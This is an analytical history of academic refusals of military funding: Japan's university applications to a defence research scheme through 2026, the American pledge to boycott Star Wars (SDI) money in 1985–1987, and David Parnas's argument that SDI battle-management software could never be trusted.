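### What happened to the applications

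The figures up to 2025 come from the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *安全保障技術研究推進制度 令和７年度の応募状況について* (2025), a notice on that year's applications. The defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, announced the 2026 figures in October, as reported in J-CAST News' *小泉進次郎防衛相、防衛研究への大学応募急増を歓迎 「姿勢は明らかに変わってきた」* (2026). The university column includes technical colleges and shared research institutes.

| Fiscal year | Budget (¥ billion) | University applications | All applications | University share |
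|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 | 109 | 53% |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 | 44 | 52% |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 22 | 104 | 21% |
| 2018 | 10.1 | 12 | 73 | 16% |
| 2019 | 10.1 | 9 | 101 | 9% |
| 2020 | 9.5 | 9 | 120 | 8% |
| 2021 | 10.1 | 12 | 91 | 13% |
| 2022 | 10.1 | 11 | 102 | 11% |
| 2023 | 11.2 | 23 | 119 | 19% |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 44 | 203 | 22% |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 123 | 340 | 36% |
| 2026 | 12.9 | 291 | 560 | 52% |

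The steep fall in university applications in 2016 is weak evidence of refusal, because applications from companies and public research institutes fell by almost the same proportion. Later figures show more clearly that academics were holding back from money that other researchers wanted. In 2017 the budget grew eighteenfold, and applications from companies and public institutes rose from 21 to 82, but universities submitted one fewer than the year before. By 2019 Japan's nearly 800 universities were submitting only nine applications between them. The Council's statement was not the only cause, since opposition on campuses and universities' own rules also discouraged applications.

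In 2020 the ministry's scheme attracted more applications than in its first year, although only nine came from universities. The refusals largely kept universities out of military work for several years, but they were much less effective at denying the ministry research, because companies and public institutes still applied.

University applications then recovered, doubling in 2023, nearly doubling again in 2024, and more than doubling in each of the two years since. The ministry funded 47 projects in 2026, and universities lead 30 of them. Eleven universities won awards for the first time, among them Nagoya, Osaka and Keio, according to a Kyodo report relayed in Sputnik's *日本“軍事研究”資助應徵數激增* (2026). Koizumi said that academia's attitude to defence had clearly changed.

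### Why the refusal weakened

Between 2017 and 2025, university applications fell by more than half and then rose to over five times their 2017 level. The budget hardly changed over that period, so a bigger offer does not explain the timing of the rise. The universities' need for money had been growing for longer. Shinano Mainichi Shimbun's *〈社説〉大学と軍事研究 学問の府の責務手放すな* (2026), a regional newspaper editorial opposing the trend, compares the cuts in state grants to national universities since 2004 to a siege that starves out the defenders. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) attributes the change to geopolitical instability as well as financial pressure. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and tension with China probably made defence research easier to justify, and applications began to recover the year after the invasion.

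The ministry also made its money easier to accept. In 2025 it added subsidies for researchers' own projects alongside its commissioned work, and in 2026 it added medical themes, such as the treatment of wounds and post-traumatic stress. Medicine and medical engineering accounted for 11 of the 47 successful projects, more than any other theme. A surgeon who studies severe bleeding may not see the work as military research, so part of the latest jump may come from people who would still refuse to work on weapons. But university applications had already nearly tripled in 2025, before the ministry added the medical themes.

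Meanwhile the Council had become a less forceful opponent. Misato Matsuoka of Teikyo University told the South China Morning Post that since 2022 the Council had taken a more measured view of technology with both civilian and military uses (cited in Мулько, 2026, *Университеты Японии отбросили табу на военные исследования*). The Council had also come under political pressure. In 2020 Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six of its nominees, and the government has since turned it from a state body into a separate corporation. According to Shinano Mainichi Shimbun, the pressure stems from the 2017 statement, and the new status gives the government more room to interfere. The government says the reform is meant to make the Council more independent.

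The decisions of individual universities may have mattered most. Shinshu University, in the newspaper's home region, barred its staff from applying because the military might use their results. It lifted the ban in November 2025 and won three awards the following year, one of them for storing hydrogen and methane at normal pressure. The newspaper complains that the university's leaders rushed the change through without engaging with the staff and students who objected. The ban had held back any researchers who wanted the money, whatever they thought of the Council's promise. Once the leaders lifted it, a single willing research group could apply.

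Japan's refusal held for about eight years after the ministry first offered money, and most of today's applicants were not yet working as scientists when the Council made its promises. The 291 applications are still few for a country with several hundred thousand academics, but most of those academics have never had to choose, because their work has no obvious military use. Those who object can still decline to apply, but they can no longer count on their university to decline for everyone. The American academics who organised against SDI money in 1985 asked each colleague to promise personally to refuse it.

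## The pledge to refuse Star Wars money, 1985–1987

The American pledge was a response to a recruiting drive. On 29 March 1985, officials from IST, the branch of SDIO that funded university research, met university representatives to introduce their programme. "People go where the bucks are," said IST's director, James Ionson, as quoted in *Science and the Military*, a 1988 special issue of Science for the People, a magazine that antiwar scientists had founded during the Vietnam War.

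IST listed 17 narrow areas of research and asked for "white papers", short project descriptions from which it would choose those worth a full proposal. Vera Kistiakowsky, an MIT physicist and the daughter of George Kistiakowsky, analysed the terms in the newsletter of the Forum on Physics and Society (1986). Individual grants would last only a brief introductory period, after which IST expected researchers to join a larger consortium. IST would choose projects mainly for their usefulness to SDI, and scientific merit alone would not be enough.

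Ionson caused more offence by reportedly telling university researchers in March that their participation would add "prestige and credibility" to SDI and "influence the Congress to be more generous". According to Physics Today, MIT's president, Paul Gray, replied that officials were trying to use universities as political instruments and that "this university will not be so used". IST also boasted in a briefing document for potential applicants that the response from universities, businesses and government laboratories had been "immediate and overwhelming".

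Ionson denied that he had been seeking political support. In October he told Becker (1985), in *SDI director says Soviets have shield*, that he had only wanted to show Congress that good ideas existed outside the mainstream. Charles reports in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that when Ionson left IST after four years, he called the suggestion that it was founded partly to win over campuses "absolute garbage". But his office was already publicly presenting inquiries as enthusiasm, so a scientist who wanted only the money could expect officials to count them as a supporter.

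### Two drafts and a joint text

David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, started a campaign against SDI grants in May 1985 and took a petition to the faculty in mid-June. John Kogut and Michael Weissman, physicists at the University of Illinois, wrote another petition. The organisers later merged the two. No arms control group sponsored them, and Ann Krumboltz of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which was running its own campaign against SDI, thought this was part of their strength.

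The Cornell authors wrote that SDI and its political acceptance "depend crucially on the participation of individual scientists and engineers", according to Physics Today. They presented refusal as one step towards halting the programme. The joint text, which the American Physical Society reproduces in shortened form, emphasises the legitimacy that a university's name would give SDI in Congress. To deprive SDI of labour, the organisers needed signers who could build lasers and sensors, but any famous physicist could help deprive it of respectability, including one whose work was of no interest to the Pentagon.

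University administrators thought they could accept the money without endorsing the programme. Cornell made applicants state that the university did not allow classified research and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity. MIT's provost, Francis Low, argued that academic freedom let professors choose their research just as it let them take public positions. The Cornell physicist David Mermin answered that no disclaimer could cancel the "implicit scientific endorsement" that each application would convey to Congress. Kistiakowsky added that a university signs the contracts, provides the space and takes a share of the money for overheads, so it is involved whatever its president says.

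The signers also feared secrecy. In August and September 1985, SDIO and the White House stated that university research would generally be unclassified, but both left room for exceptions, and IST's briefing paper suggested that professors in charge of projects get security clearances. Ionson answered that universities lose interest in research once it turns into a sensitive application, and that new fundamental work would then replace it. Kistiakowsky also worried about students. Support for other basic research was falling by about 8% in a year, so many would train in SDI's chosen fields because the money was there, and would then have to choose between weapons work and a field that did not use their training.

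These reasons were more technical and political than Rotblat's or Wiener's. Sheldon Glashow, a Harvard physicist and Nobel laureate, told *Physics Today* that the idea of a foolproof missile defence offended his colleagues' scientific judgement more than their moral feelings. The study *Discursive Choices* describes the boycott as a social movement whose members moved between scientific and political language and challenged military research at universities while staying within the existing institutions. The wording of the pledge fits that description, since the signers made a political demand "as working scientists and engineers".

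### The MIT stoppage of 1969

American academics had tried a collective refusal before. Early in 1969, students and faculty at MIT planned a protest against the misuse of science but disagreed over whether to call it a strike. Many faculty thought a strike would seem aimed at their own university, according to a book review on the history site Bunk. The students formed the Science Action Coordinating Committee, and the faculty formed the Union of Concerned Scientists and persuaded the administration to endorse a day of reflection. The faculty's version prevailed, and Inside Higher Ed describes the 4 March event as a one-day research stoppage.

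Forty-eight MIT faculty members signed a manifesto for the event, which its participants called a "practical and symbolic" gesture, according to *Science, The Public, and Social Change*. That account and others stress the Vietnam War, but The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Ignores Protest at M.I.T*, published beforehand, reported that the main target was Sentinel, an earlier missile defence system, and that few Harvard researchers seemed likely to join. *March 4* (Allen, 1970) collects the talks.

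Participants in the earlier stoppage gave up research for a single day and made no commitment beyond it. Signers of the SDI pledge agreed to refuse money from a named source, with no end date. The earlier organisations were still useful in 1985, when a committee with the same name as the students' committee handed out the pledge at MIT.

### How many signed

The organisers supplied most of the counts below. They appeared in Physics Today, including its article *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*, The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985), Science for the People, and a Christian Science Monitor report quoted alongside the Berkeley statement by Thompson and colleagues.

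| Date | Signatures | Support within departments |
|---|---|---|
| End of September 1985 | About 200 at the University of Illinois | 53 of 73 physics faculty at Illinois |
| October 1985 | No national total; more than 40 campuses | Majorities in 12 physics faculties |
| 13 May 1986 | 3,700 faculty and 2,800 graduate students | Majorities in 59 physics research departments |
| October 1986 | Nearly 7,000 | Nearly 60% of the combined physics faculties of 20 top-ranked universities |
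| Around the end of 1987 | More than 7,000 | 57% of the faculty in the 20 highest-rated physics departments; at least half in 112 science and engineering departments |

The organisers collected most of their American signatures in the first year. Wright later said that most scientists go back to their classes and research once an issue feels less immediate. Kistiakowsky saw little point in continuing, since there were few newcomers to ask and she did not want to harass colleagues who had already declined.

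Support varied even among leading universities. By October 1985, according to NZPA-Reuter, three-quarters of Princeton's physicists and 60% of its mathematicians had signed, but only a third of Harvard's physicists had. These percentages cannot be extended to American scientists in general, because they come from departments where someone had circulated the pledge, and the best figures come from physics.

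The counts also combine signers who could have won SDI money with those who could not. Steven Weinberg and Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar both signed, but they were theorists whose work had little to do with missile defense, and the same was probably true of Princeton's mathematicians. Those with the most funding to refuse were often engineers. Cornell's director of electrical engineering estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty there had shown some interest in SDI contracts, mainly those who worked on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams.

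SDIO seems to have had plenty of applicants. Ionson told Becker that IST had received between 2,700 and 3,000 proposals, each involving at least three people. Even if some names appeared on several proposals, that could be as many people as signed the pledge in the United States. He was probably counting white papers, which took little effort to write, and many must have come from companies and other laboratories. Still, the pledge is much better evidence that leading physicists disapproved of SDI than that scientists were unwilling to work on it.

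Some signers and sympathisers made real sacrifices. Probstein, a mechanical engineer and missile expert at MIT, hesitated to turn down SDI funding because other sources were scarce, but refused it and said he wanted to work on energy and the environment. Harrison Barrett of the University of Arizona went further than the pledge required. He had worked on optical computing for 20 years with Air Force support, but the field had become "very politicized", so he moved his efforts to medical imaging.

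The pledge also spread abroad. By the start of 1988 Science for the People counted more than 12,000 signers worldwide, including over 3,000 in Japan and 1,300 in Canada. A British version, with much of its wording taken almost unchanged from the Berkeley statement, began to circulate in May 1986. By early November its promoters had taken it to at least 30 science departments at 24 universities, where 545 of 1,051 scientists had signed, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*. Britain had received £25.7 million in SDI contracts by then, but £14.5 million of that had gone to government laboratories and a study of a defence for Europe. British academics were therefore refusing a share of the rest, for which they would have had to compete with industry.

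### Why laboratory staff wrote a letter instead

Scientists in industry and government could not easily sign the pledge. Professors can choose which grants to seek, but laboratory staff usually work on whatever their employer has agreed to do. Pierre Hohenberg, a physicist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, explained that promising not to solicit SDI funds would be meaningless for people who did not solicit funds. He said that promising not to work on SDI "is the same as saying you want to quit your job".

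Hohenberg and 13 others therefore drafted the open letter to Congress. In a March covering note, Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986) invited signatures only from current or former staff of industrial and government laboratories, and promised not to attribute to signers any view that the letter did not state. Five of the 14 sponsors were Nobel laureates. Several sponsors, including J. Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, had retired from their laboratories and so had less to fear from an employer. More than 2,100 people from over 130 laboratories eventually signed.

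The letter was also milder than the pledge in substance. Its signers thought that Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" could not be met in the foreseeable future, and that a partial defence would escalate the arms race. But they asked Congress only to limit SDI to exploratory research. Hohenberg said the aim was to hold the programme to what the administration claimed it was. The signers were dissenting from within, and some may have been doing SDI work at the time.

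Outside a university, the stronger promise could mean giving up a well-paid job, as the physicist Richard Ruquist did in 1987. He had done military research for 27 years and worked at Sparta, a defence contractor heavily involved in SDI. In 1986 his own calculations convinced him that a missile shield would be inherently vulnerable. He thought staying was "somewhat dishonest", but he stayed because deployment seemed decades away. When Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger spoke of deploying a system within five to ten years, Ruquist concluded that it was dangerous as well as useless, and he quit.

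### What physicists thought of SDI

In March 1986 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a committed opponent of SDI, released a poll of 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's 1985 directory. The union had hired a polling firm, Peter D. Hart Research Associates, to interview them because petitions attract people who already agree with them, and a physicist might have many reasons for not signing. The random sample makes the results more reliable than any count of signatures.

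The physicists thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, and they opposed deploying it by 62% to 23%. Two-thirds thought it unlikely that SDI could defend the country's whole population. While 49% opposed testing and 43% favoured it, 77% favoured basic laboratory research and 21% opposed it.

That last result is awkward for the boycott, because its signers were refusing money for research. A physicist could consistently want missile defence studied but not want to do the work for SDIO, whose officials were using researchers' names to win votes. But the signers also asked Congress not to support the programme at all, which probably went further than most of their profession would have gone. The laboratory scientists' request for a smaller research programme was closer to what physicists told the pollsters.

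Other answers supported the signers' case. Opposition was strongest among physicists who said they knew most about SDI. Of the physicists polled, 47% approved of Reagan's general performance, and more supported than opposed the Trident submarine and the cruise missile, so the opposition was not simple hostility to Reagan or to weapons. The public was more hopeful about SDI, and 58% of Americans in a November 1985 CBS News/New York Times poll thought a Star Wars system could work.

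A second survey gave a more lopsided result but was much less reliable. William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, wrote to all 1,505 members of the National Academy of Sciences living in the United States. He received 530 replies, of which 461 were against SDI and 20 in favour. But he had called the programme "doomed to failure" in the first sentence of his letter and said he meant to use the results to persuade Congress, so members who disagreed had little reason to reply. The safest conclusion is that at least 461 members, or about 31% of those he wrote to, were opposed. Some 700 Academy members had already signed the Union of Concerned Scientists' separate statement, which is stronger evidence of opposition in the Academy than Shurcliff's ratio of 23 to one.

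### Replies from SDIO and its supporters

Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of SDIO, acknowledged the signers' "strong feelings" but said that only a small percentage of the technical and engineering communities had signed. He also pointed out that very little SDI research was basic research. Both replies had some merit, since engineers in companies and weapons laboratories did most of the work and the pledge was never designed for them. But Worden was responding to the claim that the boycott would deprive SDI of workers, and the organisers mostly wanted to show Congress that respected scientists rejected the programme.

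Worden also complained that physicists wrongly believed SDI was meant to be a perfect defence. He wrote in the forum's newsletter that the aim was to stop enough missiles to convince Soviet planners that an attack would serve no military purpose. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment partly supported this more modest case, finding that the United States could protect a fraction of its land-based missiles with technology that existed or soon would. But it also found that the country could not assure the survival of nearly all its people if the Soviet Union was determined to destroy its cities. Reagan had promised much more than protecting missile silos, and the Berkeley and laboratory scientists had argued that a limited system would make the arms race worse.

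Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate at Bell Laboratories, declined to sign the Union of Concerned Scientists' statement in 1985 for a different reason. He thought it would be dishonest to use his scientific credentials against a research programme he had not studied. Robert Wilson, who had shared the prize with him, signed. The same objection applies to the pledge, which scientists could sign without knowing anything about missile defence. The Hart poll suggests that ignorance was not the main source of opposition, though the poll relied on physicists' own estimates of how much they knew.

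In 1986 Frederick Seitz of Rockefeller University became acting chairman of the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World, a new group that supported SDI. Its members included John Wheeler, who had recruited for the hydrogen bomb project in 1951, and Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos. In May its spokesman told a Senate subcommittee that it was "unscientific and unwise" to oppose SDI hastily when research had barely begun. Kogut had doubted that anyone would organise a petition in favour of SDI, because he thought few physicists would defend space-based missile defence in public. The committee did organise, but it had only about 90 signers, around half of them physicists. It was newer than the boycott and claimed that thousands of other scientists agreed, but it had not yet produced their names.

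### Academic freedom

Ionson accused the boycotters of interfering with other people's research. He told Becker about a couple of letters from graduate students who had been encouraged to take their names off white papers, and called this kind of peer pressure "a gross violation of academic freedom". At Harvard, Nolan's *A Disquieting Refusal* (1985) attacked the physicists' refusal in principle as well as in substance.

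Jack Ruina of MIT, who was himself deeply concerned about SDI's goals, made a more careful case in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, published in February 1987. He accepted that academics constantly judge one another's work through peer review, and thought this proper, but he believed those judgements should concern academic merit. If colleagues also pressured one another over which causes are just, even informally, he argued, they would damage the conditions in which people choose their research.

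In *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, Siekevitz replied that the funding was already political because administrations and Congress decide what money is available, and that scientists have no obligation to accept it or to keep quiet about refusing. Siekevitz agreed with Ruina that organised resistance on campuses harmed academic life, but thought the harm mattered little compared with a nuclear arms race that might obliterate the universities.

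Siekevitz may have conceded too much, since a professor who signs a promise and asks other professors to join leaves them free to decline. Ruina's worry carries more weight when the person asking has power over the person asked, as a supervisor has over a graduate student. Joseph Ballantyne, Cornell's vice-president for research, saw no real threat to scientists there who wanted SDI work. Some Cornell campaigners had at first wanted to ban SDI research from campus. Ballantyne believed they dropped the idea because they saw it would set a dangerous precedent. In October 1985, a large majority of the Tufts University faculty voted that nobody should do SDI research on campus. A ban would have bound colleagues who disagreed, but the resolution was advisory and the administration declined to follow it.

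### Threats to critics' funding

The Pentagon could put pressure on scientists more directly than the petitioners could, because it controlled research money. At his Senate confirmation hearing in July 1985, Donald Hicks, who was to oversee all the department's research contracts, said he was not keen to fund anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims, even for basic research". In an interview the following spring, he said that professors were free to make statements, but also "free to keep their mouths shut", and that he was free not to give them the money. He answered "Absolutely" when the interviewer asked whether he really meant that only people who agreed with Pentagon policy should receive its funds.

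After the criticism that followed, the department said that Hicks had been speaking hypothetically, not stating policy. His immediate superior, William Taft, reportedly agreed with Hicks, and the Wall Street Journal supported him in an editorial. Colonel Paul Theuer, who directed an Army construction laboratory at the University of Illinois, had made a similar threat in 1985, when he ordered his staff to end all projects with people who were separating themselves from Star Wars. He withdrew the order after heavy criticism.

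Because of these threats, even a physicist with no hope of SDI money now had something to lose by signing if they held an ordinary Navy or Air Force grant. Their signature therefore became better evidence of sincere alarm. It is hard to say how many people the threats deterred from signing. Gary Marchant, who described these cases in Science for the People, noted that officials often backed down when a threat became public, and that the threats most likely to work were those that never became public.

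In 1987 Representative Dan Burton of Indiana planned a bill to cut off federal aid to public universities that banned SDI research. An activist helping to draft the bill said that no university department had formally banned the research, and hoped that news of the bill would deter any from doing so. An aide to Burton said the office wanted to punish "just the troublemakers" and not whole schools, but regretted that there was no legal way to single out individual scientists.

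## What the Star Wars boycott achieved

In October 1987 Steve Nadis, a writer for Science for the People, asked SDIO whether the boycott had affected its work. A spokesman said it had had "absolutely no impact", because the office had plenty of capable people. Nadis disagreed, but most of his evidence came from Congress and the universities, not from SDI's laboratories. The boycott probably didn't keep many workers from SDI. It may have done more to limit the program's funding, though several other pressures were also pushing Congress to do that.

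### How much work could the signers withhold?

Academics who signed could refuse only university research, which was a small part of SDI. Robert Krinsky, writing in the same issue of Science for the People, put SDI funding for academic institutions at $24 million in 1985, $133.4 million in 1986 and $101.3 million in 1987, all in 1982 prices. The 1986 figure is roughly $150 million in 1986 dollars. Congress gave SDI $3.1 billion that year, so a refusal by every academic in the country would have withheld work worth about 5% of the budget. Universities' share was under 2% in 1985 and between 3% and 4% in 1987.

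The pledge could not have reached even that limit, because its organisers' best figure for signers was 57% of the faculty in leading physics departments. If signers would otherwise have won the same share of all university funding, they withheld less than 3% of SDI's budget in 1986. That estimate is generous, because many signers were theorists with little to offer the programme, and SDIO could give the money to someone else. Budget shares are an imperfect guide, since one good idea from a university might have been worth more than an expensive test. But SDI's spending at universities grew more than fivefold in real terms between 1985 and 1986, while the pledge was spreading. It fell by about a quarter in 1987, possibly because of the boycott, but SDIO was then short of money for many kinds of work.

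In the Physics Today article *SDI*, Goodwin (1987) reported that budget cuts had forced managers to limit several technologies. They had shelved space-based lasers and were concentrating on one type of ground-based laser. Staff for three Democratic senators counted almost half of SDI's projects as restructured or reduced. Nadis, who thought the boycott was working, gave no example of a project that lacked staff.

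SDI's leaders lost people they wanted. Ionson was originally ordered to recruit the country's most brilliant minds. When many of them declined, he said that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, the head of SDIO, dismissed his opponents as a few diehards in the autumn of 1985, but a year later he admitted that their campaign was "having a lot of impact". He was complaining about lost support rather than unfilled jobs, since he said he would have liked many of the signers to be in favour of the programme. The organisers had hoped to deprive SDI of that support.

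### Researchers who took the money

Some academics took SDI money even at Cornell, where the campaign had begun. J. R. Shealy, an electrical engineer there, used it to study how to grow semiconductor crystals. Charles reported that Shealy saw SDI as a way to fund this research rather than as a project for shooting down missiles.

Doubt about SDI did not stop scientists from working on it. John Bardeen, a two-time Nobel laureate in physics, resigned from the White House Science Council after Reagan's 1983 speech because nobody had consulted the council. In 1985 he observed that few scientists thought the shield feasible, but that it had plenty of supporters because the weapons laboratories and the aerospace industry stood to gain so much from it. Bridger, who quotes him, lists Livermore, Los Alamos, General Electric and Lockheed among the main contractors. She concludes that vast numbers of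 scientists refused SDI contracts while thousands of other scientists and engineers accepted them.

### What Congress paid for

The table gives SDI requests and appropriations for the Defense and Energy departments combined. The figures are from Goodwin, except for the 1988 forecast, which comes from Scribner's mid-1987 article *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*. American fiscal years begin in the previous October.

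| Fiscal year | Requested ($ billion) | Granted ($ billion) | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2.00 | 1.62 | 81% |
| 1986 | 4.01 | 3.11 | 78% |
| 1987 | 5.41 | 3.53 | 65% |
| 1988 | 5.70 | 3.9 or less (forecast) | 68% or less |

Writers often understate how much Congress cut the 1987 request for SDI, because they compare a request of $4.8 billion with a grant of $3.5 billion, and only the second figure includes Energy Department funding. Congress more than doubled SDI's budget between 1985 and 1987, then held it at roughly $4 billion a year until 1990. The boycott therefore coincided with the end of SDI's rapid growth, but not with a fall in its funding.

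Congress cut the 1985 SDI budget request before the pledge existed, and the boycott can explain little of the 1986 cut. In July 1985, when the campaign had barely started, Mohr (1985) reported in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* that Congress was likely to cut at least $700 million from the 1986 request, and it eventually cut $900 million. If the boycott influenced a budget, it was probably the 1987 one. Congress made its largest cut to that request in October 1986, five months after the organisers had announced 6,500 signatures in Washington.

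Politicians noticed the scientists. According to Nadis, the organisers regularly briefed members of both houses, and the text of the pledge went into the Congressional Record. Senator J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana said that scientists "tore the veil of hype" from the programme. Representative George Brown of California called their opposition the third major uprising of scientists against American weapons policy, after the campaigns against atmospheric nuclear tests and antiballistic missiles.

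Neither man said that the boycott had changed a vote. Johnston's praise also covered the laboratory scientists, whose open letter he had helped send to every senator. A congressional aide told Nadis that support for SDI had become very thin, but could not say how much of this was due to the boycott. A Senate aide explained that some scientists were refusing to work on SDI, while others were working on it and saying they were worried. Together, the two groups gave Congress a sense that SDI's backers had oversold it.

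Even a small influence on Congress would have mattered more than the withheld labour. Congress cut SDI's 1987 budget request by almost $1.9 billion, about fifteen times what the programme paid universities that year. If the boycott caused even a tenth of that cut, it cost SDI more than a complete walkout by academics could have.

### Other reasons for the cuts

Congress had several reasons to spend less on SDI. In December 1985 it passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required the government to shrink its deficit each year. The Reagan administration also angered many members by reinterpreting the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty to allow more testing. Scribner blamed the cuts on that dispute and on SDI's declining technical credibility. In May 1986, 49 senators, nine of them Republicans, complained that SDI's budget had grown faster than its technology progressed.

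The technical doubts predated the boycott. In April 1984 Ashton Carter, a physicist writing for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, concluded that a near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to serve as a basis for national policy. Some conservative supporters of SDI, including Senator Dan Quayle and Representative Jack Kemp, told Reagan that another ten years of feasibility studies was "not politically sustainable". They wanted simpler defences deployed by the end of the decade.

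Two other events came too late to affect the 1987 budget but could have affected the 1988 one. Opponents of SDI defeated some of its supporters in the elections of November 1986, a month after Congress had passed the 1987 budget. The American Physical Society's study of directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and particle beams, appeared in April 1987.

The society had commissioned the study soon after Reagan's speech. Its panel concluded that it would take at least a decade of intensive research just to find out whether these weapons could ever provide an effective defence. Bridger contrasts the society's readiness to act on SDI with its reluctance to take public positions on the Vietnam War. The study gave Congress a technical assessment by specialists who had spent years on the question, which a pledge could not provide. But its conclusion was an argument for patience, and a legislator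 could use it to support a smaller research programme without agreeing that scientists should refuse to take part.

### David Parnas's resignation

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, made the best-known individual refusal. He was an American citizen who had consulted for the US Naval Research Laboratory since 1972 and had worked on the weapon-delivery software for a fighter aircraft. On 5 June 1985 SDIO appointed him, at $1,000 a day, to a panel on the computing needed to manage a missile battle. He attended its first meeting and resigned on 28 June. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, no other scientist hired by SDIO was known to have quit.

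In his resignation letter, Parnas wrote that he could not in good conscience accept further payment for useless effort. He had seen almost everyone at the meeting dazzled by the money on offer, and he admitted that he liked money and technical challenges too. He stressed that he did not object to weapons development in general. He enclosed eight short papers explaining his decision, and four days later sent copies to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser.

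The letter also reached John Poindexter, the deputy national security adviser. Jack Matlock, a National Security Council official, passed it to him with the papers in a memo of 20 September, now in the Reagan Library's folder of council papers *CHRON September 1985 (3)* (1985). Matlock knew that Poindexter was interested in the software, and he had arranged for Poindexter to discuss SDI's technical prospects with an army scientist. In December Parnas told a congressional committee that the country could not trust the software (Gordon, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, 1985).

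### Why the software could never be trusted

The papers that accompanied the letter became Parnas's *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He began by explaining why people trust other kinds of engineering. Most physical systems behave smoothly within their working range: a small change in the input produces a small change in the output, so engineers can use mathematics to rule out surprises between the points they have tested. But a program moves among an enormous number of separate states, and a tiny change can send it into a quite different one. Nobody can test every state, and programs lack the repeated structure that lets engineers check computer hardware piece by piece. Programmers expect to make mistakes, and they find many only when people use the program.

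A missile defence would give them little chance to do so. Its programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, and the Soviet Union could change some of these on the day of the attack. The attack might also destroy some of the computers, sensors and communication links, and nobody could predict which. Engineers had built software that could survive failures, but only failures that were rare, independent of one another and predictable from experience.

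The software would also have to work the first time. Nobody could test the whole system realistically without a nuclear war, and a battle lasting perhaps half an hour would leave no time for repairs. Parnas contrasted this with ordinary military practice, in which programmers flew by helicopter to Navy ships to fix software. The calculations would have strict deadlines, but the designers could not know the heaviest load the computers would face. The program would also be far larger than any before it, with many parts that different teams would keep changing.

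Parnas then considered possible remedies. Better programming methods reduced errors but did not eliminate them, and they worked best for people who had built similar systems before, which nobody had. The artificial intelligence of the time often relied on rules copied from human experts. He thought such programs were unpredictable, and doubted that any expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Having computers write the program would not help if people could not specify correctly what it should do.

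Mathematical proof had the same weakness. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. Computer scientists have since verified much larger programs, but he also objected that a proof, whatever the program's size, shows only that the program meets its specification, which might be wrong about the enemy.

He concluded that the system might work but that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". That uncertainty was enough to defeat Reagan's purpose, because a country that could not trust its missile defense would still have to rely on nuclear deterrence.

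Parnas also answered colleagues who agreed with him about the software but wanted SDI to continue because it might pay for good research. He asked whether it was honest to take money the public was providing in the hope of a shield. He argued that SDIO was a poor judge of research, because it was too busy promoting the programme and because everyone on its computing panel stood to profit if the programme continued.

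### The panel's reply

SDIO first responded that Parnas had given up too soon. Commander James Offutt, the official Parnas had addressed his letter to, told Mohr that current programming techniques probably would not be reliable enough. But he said the panel's job was to find new ones, and that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. Charles Seitz of Caltech, another panel member, was still undecided.

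That December, the remaining members published a fuller answer, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). They concluded that the software could be built with technology that could be developed within several years, if SDIO changed the design of the whole system. They complained that contractors had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as something to add later, at less than 5% of the total cost.

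The panel recommended a decentralised system in which satellites would form small battle groups that could act mainly on local information, with central command keeping overall authority. It saw no need for every part of the defence to share one exact picture of the battle. Two groups might sometimes shoot at the same warhead, but the panel estimated that tight coordination to prevent this would improve performance by only about 20% and make the system much harder to build and test.

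The panel also used this design to address the problem of testing. It conceded that nobody could run a full-scale test short of war, but pointed out that the same was true of America's nuclear missiles. People trust those missiles because one's failure does not generally cause another's. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can estimate how a larger number would perform. If battle groups were similarly independent, engineers could test a few and infer how the whole defence would work.

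The panel had a good answer to Parnas's worry about size and complexity, but a weaker one to his worry about the enemy. Groups that run the same software share the same assumptions, so an unexpected decoy could fool all of them at once, even if each had performed well in tests. The panel also had a more modest aim than Reagan. It hoped that a system built between 2000 and 2010 would leave Soviet planners unsure whether an attack could succeed, and did not expect early versions to provide a near-perfect defence. Parnas could therefore be right about Reagan's shield even if engineers could build something less ambitious, as the panel believed.

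### One resignation and thousands of signatures

Parnas's resignation contributed more to the technical debate than the pledge did. He gave reasons that other specialists could check, and SDIO had to respond to them. SDIO's own panel rejected the contractors' designs and called battle management and communications the "paramount" problem of strategic defence. SDIO agreed that this problem might hold up everything else. The panel might have reached its view without Parnas, since an earlier government study had given a similar warning, but the panel's report thanks him among others.

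He was also harder to dismiss as a political opponent, because SDIO had chosen him as an expert, he had worked on weapons for years, and he was giving up well-paid work. He also risked his military contracts. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), an interview with Peace Magazine, he said he had expected to lose them all immediately, but he kept them.

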